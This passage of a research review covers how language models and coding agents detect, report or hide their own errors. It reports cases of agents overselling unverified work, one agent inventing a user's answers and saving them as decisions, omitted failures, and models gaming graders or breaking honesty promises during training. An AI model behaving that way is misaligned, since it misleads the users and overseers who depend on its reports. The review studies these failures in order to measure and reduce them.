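| Right | 700 | 50 |
| Wrong | 50 | 200 |

A probe that reproduced only the model's verdict would have an AUROC of 0.87 on this batch, so an ordinary test would make it look like a good detector of errors, including confident ones. Yet it would rate all 50 accepted errors as more likely to be correct than any of the 50 rejected right answers.

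In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested probes on these two groups. Four open models answered each question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, chose one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer. Lu used only pairs where the model's probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. One set of questions was mathematical, and the other asked for the names of film actors.

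The simplest probe was the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. Lu calculated it on one subject and tested it on the other. Across all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe ranked wrong answers the model had accepted above right answers it had rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs, even though the probe's training data didn't include the model's verdicts.

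Lu then calculated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness. For self-judgement, Lu took the average difference between accepted and rejected answers, first among right answers and then among wrong ones, and averaged the two so that the direction would not reflect correctness. Lu calculated the correctness direction the same way, with the roles reversed. When applied to the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the verdict with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance in every case. Within a subject, it beat chance in only one of eight tests.

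The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the test does not measure how often a model accepts an error in normal use. It also leaves out questions that a model gets wrong all eight times, which include many of the most persistent confident errors. The probe is a simple difference of averages, so a more flexible one trained for a particular task might do better. Still, Lu shows that good performance on a new subject is not enough to establish that a probe detects correctness. The probe also needs testing on cases where the model's verdict is wrong.

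### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models are poor at reporting what they know, training might fix the problem. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the predictions tracked. They used multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. The models predicted their accuracy before answering, and answered without writing out any reasoning.

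For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues also calculated output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. If that favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01. A prediction of about 0.9 therefore follows consistency, while a prediction close to zero follows accuracy.

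Before training, the models' stated predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, predictions from a probe trained along with the model had an average correlation of 0.73, and the improvement held for every model and set of questions. The two figures are not fully comparable, and some of the gain may come from reading the model's activations instead of its text.

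The average also combines subjects with very different results. In arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The medical predictions were high on many questions that the model almost always got wrong. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although a model that reliably picks the same wrong option scores much lower.

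Arithmetic is probably easier here because its test questions closely resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' predictions tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions were closer to accuracy when similar questions had appeared in training and closer to consistency when they had not.

One explanation in the paper is that a model can learn how often it is right on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar topics, it can rely only on how strongly it favors each option. If it favors a false answer as strongly as a true one, both can produce the same internal signal. Some confident errors would then be undetectable from the model's internal signals, however good its training.

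That conclusion may be too pessimistic for current systems. The ten models were small, mostly between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and compressed to save memory. They could not work through a problem or check a source. Consistency is also a useful signal. Even in medicine, the predictions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy, because a competent model is usually right when its answers agree. Yang and colleagues report that trained self-assessment transfers to new subjects, but this does not show that it detects confident errors there, because consistency transfers too.

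### When repeated answers agree on a mistake

Self-consistency, like comparing two meshes, can miss an error that all the answers share. For the load that produces the displacement sin(8πx), both meshes gave a flat string, so the estimated error was zero even though both were wrong. Similarly, if a model gives the same wrong answer 97% of the time, ten independent replies will all contain that answer about 74% of the time, and their complete agreement would look like an estimated error of zero.

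Halving the mesh again revealed the waves in the string because a finer mesh can represent shapes that a coarse one cannot. Asking the same model the same question another hundred times is less informative, because it only measures the 97% more precisely. With enough replies, self-consistency approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a second attempt repeats a mistake, using six small open models and questions about medical images. When a model answered a question wrongly, it had to solve it again without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. If that rate applied to the earlier batch with 100 wrong outputs, comparing two attempts would flag at most 21 of them.

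Comparing two attempts is more useful when the second attempt determines what to check. Suppose one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right. Jin and colleagues have a fresh copy of the model look only for the shadow's position, without showing it either answer, so the decision rests on evidence from the image rather than a vote between two guesses. In a first trial, this check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. The gain is modest, and this version can start only when the two attempts disagree.

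### Does it matter who wrote the answer?

Models are often worse at correcting a mistake in their own reply than the same mistake in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this the *self-correction blind spot*. In one example, a model corrects a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3. When Tsui places the same sentence at the start of the model's own reply, the model ends the reply there without correcting the mistake.

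Tsui measures the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (success with the model's error / success with the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right final answer falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

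Much of this blind spot seems to be a habit learned from training data. Ordinary training examples contain few cases where the writer notices a mistake and corrects it, while examples from reasoning models contain many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76.0%. The training result suggests that models trained on long reasoning may have a smaller blind spot.

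However, Tsui inserted those errors deliberately, so the models were often capable of correcting them. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as though they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author helps when the model can recognize a mistake, but does little when the model treats the mistake as correct.

In practice, a user can make this change by starting a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Song added five errors to each, then had the same model review them under different conditions. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

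| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Inserted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 0.286 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 0.271 |
| New session, finished work and original request | 21.8% | 0.238 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 0.217 |

Review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its small advantage over a single review in the same session could easily be chance. Song made stronger claims in the first version of the paper but withdrew them after excluding a run with unverifiable records and testing the results across runs. The scoring counted only the inserted errors, so flagging a genuine mistake by Claude would have counted as a false alarm.

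Jin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a new session is not enough to stop models from favoring their own errors. Six models judged answers in a fresh context without being told who had written them, and on average they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A model that would accept half of another model's errors would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

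These acceptances matter more when a system uses them as feedback. Jin and colleagues had a model answer, check and revise over five rounds. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 67% to 96% were wrong but accepted at the end, depending on the question set, and at most 5.9% ended up right.

Hiding the answer during the check helps models detect slightly more errors in mathematics and science. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write questions about the facts and calculations behind an answer, then respond to those questions without seeing the original answer. The models detected 59% of wrong answers, up from 55%, with no increase in false alarms.

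### Are stronger models' errors harder to catch?

The errors of stronger models seem harder to catch, at least for other language models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions when the solver was stronger. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes visible. A strong solver is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

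*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. Claude labelled most steps as correct, whoever had written them, so its difficulty came partly from a general tendency to under-report errors.

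Larger models may be better at locating an error once they know that one exists. Samanta and colleagues told models with 3 to 120 billion parameters that a solution was wrong and asked them to find the first faulty step. Larger models were more accurate, and models that had written their reasoning as separate steps did better than those given continuous text. The reference answers came from three Claude models, and all three agreed on only 68% of cases, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact scores. The main obstacle was deciding whether a solution was wrong at all, and larger models were not consistently better at that.

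A stronger model can leave fewer undetected errors even if it detects a smaller share of them, because it makes fewer errors overall. In Li's test on school mathematics, GPT-3.5 missed 31 of its 168 errors (18%), while DeepSeek, a much more accurate model, missed 13 of its 30 (43%). DeepSeek made so few errors that its percentage is imprecise, and Li's evidence that it was also worse at correcting them is weak for the same reason. For someone relying on the answers a model leaves unflagged, the number of missed errors matters more than the share.

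## Do AI agents admit failures in finished work, and can they be trained to?

An agent usually ends a programming task with a short summary of what it did. Someone who can't read the whole change has to rely on that summary, in which the agent may report a failing test, leave it out or claim that everything works. An agent can also estimate the chance that its work is right. Where tests decide the outcome, researchers can compare those estimates with the test results.

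### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, made this comparison with three leading models of the time, which newer ones have since replaced. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems that require changes to about four files on average. Each model attempted the tasks, and then another copy of the same model estimated the chance that each finished patch (the proposed code change) was correct. The second copy could read the files but could not see any test results.

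GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates amount to 27 predicted failures, compared with 65 actual failures. Its effectivity index is the ratio of the two, 0.42. The table also shows the results when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating.

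| Model | Actual failures | Predicted failures, ordinary review | Index | Predicted failures, bug-finding review | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65 | 27 | 0.42 | 39 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78 | 23 | 0.29 | 38 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 39 | 0.53 | 53 | 0.73 |

A team could use such estimates to accept patches with estimates of at least 70% and send the rest to a person. In ordinary review, 72% of the three models' 216 failed patches received estimates that high, so about 155 would have been accepted unread. The bug-finding prompt lowered the share to 45%, or almost 100 patches. In normal use, agents can often run some tests themselves, so they may do better than these reviewers did.

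### Better numbers without better ranking

If a model is consistently too optimistic, the simplest remedy is to lower its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT with *Platt scaling*, which replaces each estimate s with

new estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses a and b so that the new estimates match the recorded outcomes. This cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. With only 100 tasks, a fitted curve can look better than it would on new tasks, but the improvement is too large for that to explain much of it.

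Rescaling the estimates hardly helps in choosing which patches to review. As long as a is positive, the formula keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Its uncertainty range is 0.46 to 0.70, so GPT may have done no better than chance. When estimates contain so little information, a good fit moves nearly all of them close to the overall success rate of 35%, which makes them much like the constant scores in the earlier examples.

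The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 percentage points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the ranking did not improve. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches but only 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64, but with so few tasks, both gains could be due to chance.

Some individual cases do suggest that the prompt changes what the reviewer looks for. One patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library catalogue retrieves. The ordinary reviewer thought the addition looked consistent with the existing code and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field from the result and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. Bug-finding reviews took about twice as many steps as ordinary ones and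 cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

Seeing the finished patch may make the estimates worse. When the models estimated their chances before anyone wrote code, their AUROCs were 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, all slightly higher than in ordinary review. None of these differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the models from how hard the task was.

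An agent can have an index close to 1 and still be unable to tell which of its runs will fail. While Claude was still working, its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The last two figures imply 63 and 83 failures, for indices of 0.86 and 1.14, much closer to 1 than in either kind of review. But the AUROC at both points was 0.52, barely better than chance. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so a falling estimate was not a sign of failure.

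### Not knowing and not saying

An agent can leave a failure out of its summary because it never noticed the failure, or because it noticed and did not report it. These problems need different remedies. Suppose 100 pieces of work are faulty, and the agent has seen evidence of the fault in 60 of them but mentions only 30 of those in its summaries. If it reported every fault it had seen evidence of, it would give 30 more warnings. The remaining 40 faults would stay hidden until the agent, or something else, became better at finding them.

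Kaddour's reviewers mostly did not know, since their estimates were poor even when a researcher asked for them directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests before the model's release in May, argues that early versions of Claude omitted important facts because they had not noticed them, while recent versions increasingly notice such facts but still fail to mention them.

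One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a record of a coding session in which something went wrong, such as a failing test, a missing feature or a design decision that nobody approved. A user then asks for a summary without asking about problems, and sometimes adds that the work looks great. The record already contains the failure, so the test mostly measures whether the model reports it, not whether it can find it. Opus 4.8 left out the important events 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from the same year. Anthropic also reported at launch that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, to let flaws in its own code pass without comment.

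Later models seem to have kept most of this improvement. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of the system card for those models, reports a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these rates describes Anthropic's newest models, because its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduced a still more capable model in September.

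Every session in Anthropic's summary test contains a failure, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a model that added warnings to everything could do well. Paired cases like Zhang and Beheshti's medical notes would catch such a model. Anthropic points out that the sessions are also shorter than many in which the problem occurs, and that Opus 4.8 had not done the work it was summarizing.

Other tests in the system card involve both noticing a problem and reporting it. In one, Claude must analyse data with a few broken measurements, which existing code may treat as zeros, distorting the average. The most common failure among the models was to notice the problem but report the distorted number anyway. Opus 4.8 never did this. In another test, Claude must work out what value a program will use when a function in another file silently limits it. Opus 4.7 was wrong in 25% of cases because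 it guessed instead of tracing the code, while Opus 4.8 made no mistakes. Anthropic describes these tests as relatively simple, so perfect scores mainly show that future models will need harder ones.

### Overselling in real sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary use. It defines *overselling* as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. The accurate picture must have been available to the agent, for example in a test result or an error message. Honest mistakes that the agent had no way to detect don't count, so the measure mostly covers problems the agent could have reported but didn't.

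A language model, Claude Opus 5, applied these rules to each session. It found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. It classed 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of the internal ones as severe. For each severe case, another model first argued that nothing was wrong, then decided whether to uphold the verdict.

Most of the overselling was fairly mild. In one session, an agent wrote and published the code for a new link in a website's menu, then listed the link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the menu because the page was behind a login. In a severe case, a planning tool was meant to ask the user 16 questions, but it was broken and returned an empty reply each time. The agent invented an answer to every question, saved them all as the user's decisions, and presented a summary to the user,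 who then asked where the answers had come from.

The two overall rates are so different that neither represents coding agents in general. The users, tasks and models all differed, and about 78% of the public sessions used one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Neither rate is comparable with Anthropic's 3.7%, because Transluce counts any misleading claim in a session, even if the agent corrects it later, while Anthropic counts important failures missing from a single summary. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because someone has to check the entire session to establish that a fact is missing.

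AI agents may oversell their work more often when it is difficult to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher reports that agents frequently oversell their work on long, difficult projects with little supervision. The researcher says that using agents this way probably makes the problem both more common and easier to see. This is one person's experience, but people most need reliable flags on this kind of work.

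### Why grading can reward a guess

Part of the explanation may be that developers train and compare models using tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of being right would score higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining. One was SWE-bench, on which an agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

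A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The examiner can set k = t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. The penalty is then 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. Examiners could then check whether, at a threshold of 90%, at least 90% of the answers the model chooses to give are right.

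OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The last two columns here apply the scoring rule to those results, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
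| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

Without a penalty for errors, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini despite making almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 reverses the order. With a penalty of 1, both models would have scored higher by declining every question, because even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

A penalty for wrong answers can make declining worthwhile, but a model still has to decline the questions it would get wrong. On four sets of factual questions, Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers than the five other Claude models Anthropic compared, mainly because it declined more often. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1, Opus 4.8 scored about the same as Opus 4.7. It must therefore have lost about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided,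 compared with Opus 4.7. That can be worthwhile where errors do serious harm, but it is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is better at recognizing which of its answers are wrong.

Kaddour's results show that a model that correctly interprets a stated penalty will still guess if it overestimates its chance of success. With a penalty of 1, Gemini should have submitted a patch only if its chance of success was above 50%. Its average estimate was 77%, which would have made submitting worth 0.54 points per task. Its actual success rate was 22%, so submitting lost 0.56 points per task.

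### A reward for stating the true probability

A developer can also pay for the confidence estimate itself during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

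where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The right-hand side is largest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27, and stating 100% earns 0.20. An honest estimate earns p² on average, which increases with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

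The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Some other penalties create this problem even when right answers receive a point. Under the logarithmic penalty, which is common in statistics, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% scores about −0.07 on average, including the point for correctness. The model would do better with a deliberately wrong answer and a confidence of zero, which scores zero.

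The Brier reward is also higher when a model better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. It does best by stating 60% confidence every time, which earns an average of 0.36. If it learns to separate the answers into two equal groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%, stating those percentages earns an average of (0.81 + 0.09)/2, or 0.45. The model can earn the extra reward only if it has some information that separates the groups.

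Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, which left many questions without a sure answer. The comparison includes a separate model they trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right. "Other tasks" are six sets of questions not used in training.

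| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

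The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task. It also made stated confidence informative, whereas confidence under the ordinary reward was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks the calibration error was still 0.21, although confidence still tended to be higher for correct answers. When asked the same question several times, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers, each with high confidence. The proof applies only to a perfectly trained model on the tasks it was rewarded for, so it doesn't cover other tasks.

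The gain in discrimination was also less impressive than the gain in calibration. On the training task, the token probabilities of the model trained only for right answers had an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence after Brier training had 0.69. Some of the information was therefore already in the token probabilities but missing from the text. On other tasks, the token probabilities scored 0.60 and the stated confidence 0.68, so Brier training may have done more than bring existing information into the text.

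### Matching confidence to consistency

Training with a Brier penalty requires knowing which answers are right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead mainly train the model to state confidence that matches its self-consistency. They still give a smaller, separate reward for right answers.

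The model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its answer, and the program compares these figures with the consistency of that sentence across other samples. The share of sentences for which the two roughly agree is the answer's faithfulness, F. The model also has to predict F. The program then calculates

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

and, for answers that are more faithful than average, multiplies the part of the training signal due to faithfulness by 1 + Z. If three of four sentences match, F is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.5, Z is about 0.94, so the signal for that answer almost doubles. Training therefore favours faithful answers whose faithfulness the model also judged accurately.

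On the paper's measure of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, averaged over ten sets of questions. Both scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given only a special prompt and reached 0.70. The same training without the Z factor brought Llama to 0.77 but Qwen to only 0.51. Liu and colleagues trained no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

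This training makes a model better at reporting its own uncertainty, but a model can meet the main training target and still make the confident errors that self-consistency misses. Results were also mixed for how well consistency predicts correctness. The Brier score improved from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. For Llama it improved from 0.33 to 0.26, but training without the Z factor brought it down to 0.20.

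### Confessions

Training may also discourage an agent from reporting a failure it has detected. If one reward covers both the work and the report on it, admitting a shortcut can lower the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive by scoring the report separately.

After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking received a prompt for a *confession*, a report that had to list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgements. Another model scored the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affected the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to breaking a rule without lowering that reward.

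In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the labels were wrong. They could have fooled a grader who didn't count the words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke an instruction. That share would be 11% if the model broke an instruction in 40% of cases, and 44% if it did so in 10%. The announcement gives no comparable average for false alarms, in which the model confesses to something it didn't do. Without both rates, nobody can work out how many confessions a reviewer would have to read to find one real violation.

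According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. If so, confessions work well for mistakes that a model detects but would otherwise leave unreported, and hardly help with those it fails to detect. In the earlier example of 100 faulty pieces of work, they might raise the number of warnings from 30 to nearly 60, but the other 40 faults would still go unreported. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

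### Learning to please the grader

The model that scores each confession can be wrong, so training might teach an agent to confess whatever scores well, much as optimizing against a learned error estimate finds the cases that the estimate gets wrong. For example, an agent could admit small faults that the scorer can detect and omit larger ones that the scorer misses.

OpenAI looked for this effect by using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. As expected, the answers got worse, scoring higher with the weak model but lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the scorer. This is encouraging, but lying may be harder when the scorer can check the relevant evidence than on a project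 too large for anyone to check.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a reason for more concern. A model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. They kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognize the test. If the copies then behave differently, their behaviour depends on their beliefs about the grader.

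They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents claim that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents claim that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
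| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training also tended to side more with the grader and less with users or developers. None of these versions had received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment tested broken promises, and the results might differ for confessions.

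The late version's 9% shows that a model can behave honestly when it believes that graders reward honesty. That honesty may not last if the model believes that no grader is present, or that the grader can't detect an omission. A good score on an honesty test would not rule this out, because the test has a grader. Anthropic found that an early training version of Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would check, even when nothing in the task mentioned one. In one case, while adding a post to a business's social media schedule, the model listed the features a grader would probably look for. Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be modest but considers the trend worth watching. Studies of real sessions, such as Transluce's, are less prone to this problem because the agents are doing ordinary work for real users.

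Højmark's method could directly test whether a model's confessions depend on what it believes scorers reward. Researchers would take two copies of a model trained to confess, then teach one that scorers reward a complete list of faults and the other that they reward a clean report. Both copies would then do the same faulty work. If they confessed equally often, that would be good evidence that the confessions do not depend on this belief. If the copy that expected a reward for clean reports confessed much less often, a low miss rate in testing would be weak evidence that the model admits its faults when no one will grade the work.

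## What can statistics guarantee about a flag?

A model that fails to flag 5% of its errors in a test may miss many more in actual use. A test result can guarantee performance on new outputs only under an assumption that links them to the tested ones. *Conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods, needs just one such assumption. It works with any error score, even one from a system nobody understands, because it uses only the order of the scores.

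### Ninety-nine known errors

Suppose people check a random sample of a system's past outputs and find 99 wrong ones. Each output has an error score, and a higher score means more reason for suspicion. They then flag every new output that scores at or above the fifth-lowest score among those 99.

A new wrong output goes unflagged only if it scores below that threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of 100 errors, counting itself. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of going unflagged is 5/100. Ties can only reduce this, so the miss rate is at most 5%. Statisticians call the same-source assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the 100 cases arrived carries no information. With n known errors, a threshold at the k-th lowest gives a limit of k/(n + 1), so the lowest limit 99 errors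 can support is 1%.

This argument holds however poor the score is. If the scores are random numbers, about 95% of outputs will reach the threshold, whether they are right or wrong. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, the system would flag about 950, and 855 of those would be right. The table shows results for better scores, assuming that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. Each threshold catches 95 of the 100 errors.

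| AUROC of the score | Right outputs flagged | All outputs flagged | Error rate among unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 855 | 950 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 680 | 775 | 2.2% |
| 0.81 | 591 | 686 | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 223 | 318 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 45 | 140 | 0.6% |

The open models that Xie and colleagues tested had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, so people would have to review about 700 outputs or more. Only the score with an AUROC of 0.99 fits the review budget of 150 outputs. Any score can therefore give a low miss rate, but only a good score can do so with few false alarms. These two properties correspond loosely to reliability and efficiency bounds in numerical analysis.

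The 5% is also an average over the possible sets of 99 errors. About one set in 40 would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 10%. The 99 errors also have to come from a random sample in which people checked every output. Errors collected from users' complaints would exclude the ones that nobody noticed, which are probably the ones with low scores. At an error rate of 10%, finding 99 errors in a random sample takes about 990 checks.

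### Limiting the errors people accept

With random scores, the unflagged outputs have an error rate of 10%, the same as the whole batch, even though the flag misses only 5% of the errors. Someone who plans to use the unflagged outputs without reading them needs a limit on that error rate rather than on the share of errors missed. *Selective prediction*, an idea that goes back to at least 1970, aims to provide this limit by having a system withhold the outputs it is least sure of. A developer can set a threshold on the model's confidence without changing the model, or train it to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to decline.

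Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the threshold with a guarantee. They take a sample of outputs with known answers and count how many a given threshold accepts (m) and how many of those are wrong (e). They then find the error rate b at which a count as low as e would be just barely plausible:

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing j from 0 to e

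Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from m, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. If a threshold accepts 500 outputs and 5 are wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but with δ = 5% the bound is about 2.1%. Their program searches for the threshold that accepts the most outputs while keeping the bound b below the target. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will have a low error count by chance, so the program divides δ by the number of tries.

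They tested this on image recognition with δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the network was right 93.5% of the time. With a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, it labelled 79% of new images, and with a limit of 5% it labelled 96%. On the harder ImageNet, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% while labelling almost 60% of the images, counting the network as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses.

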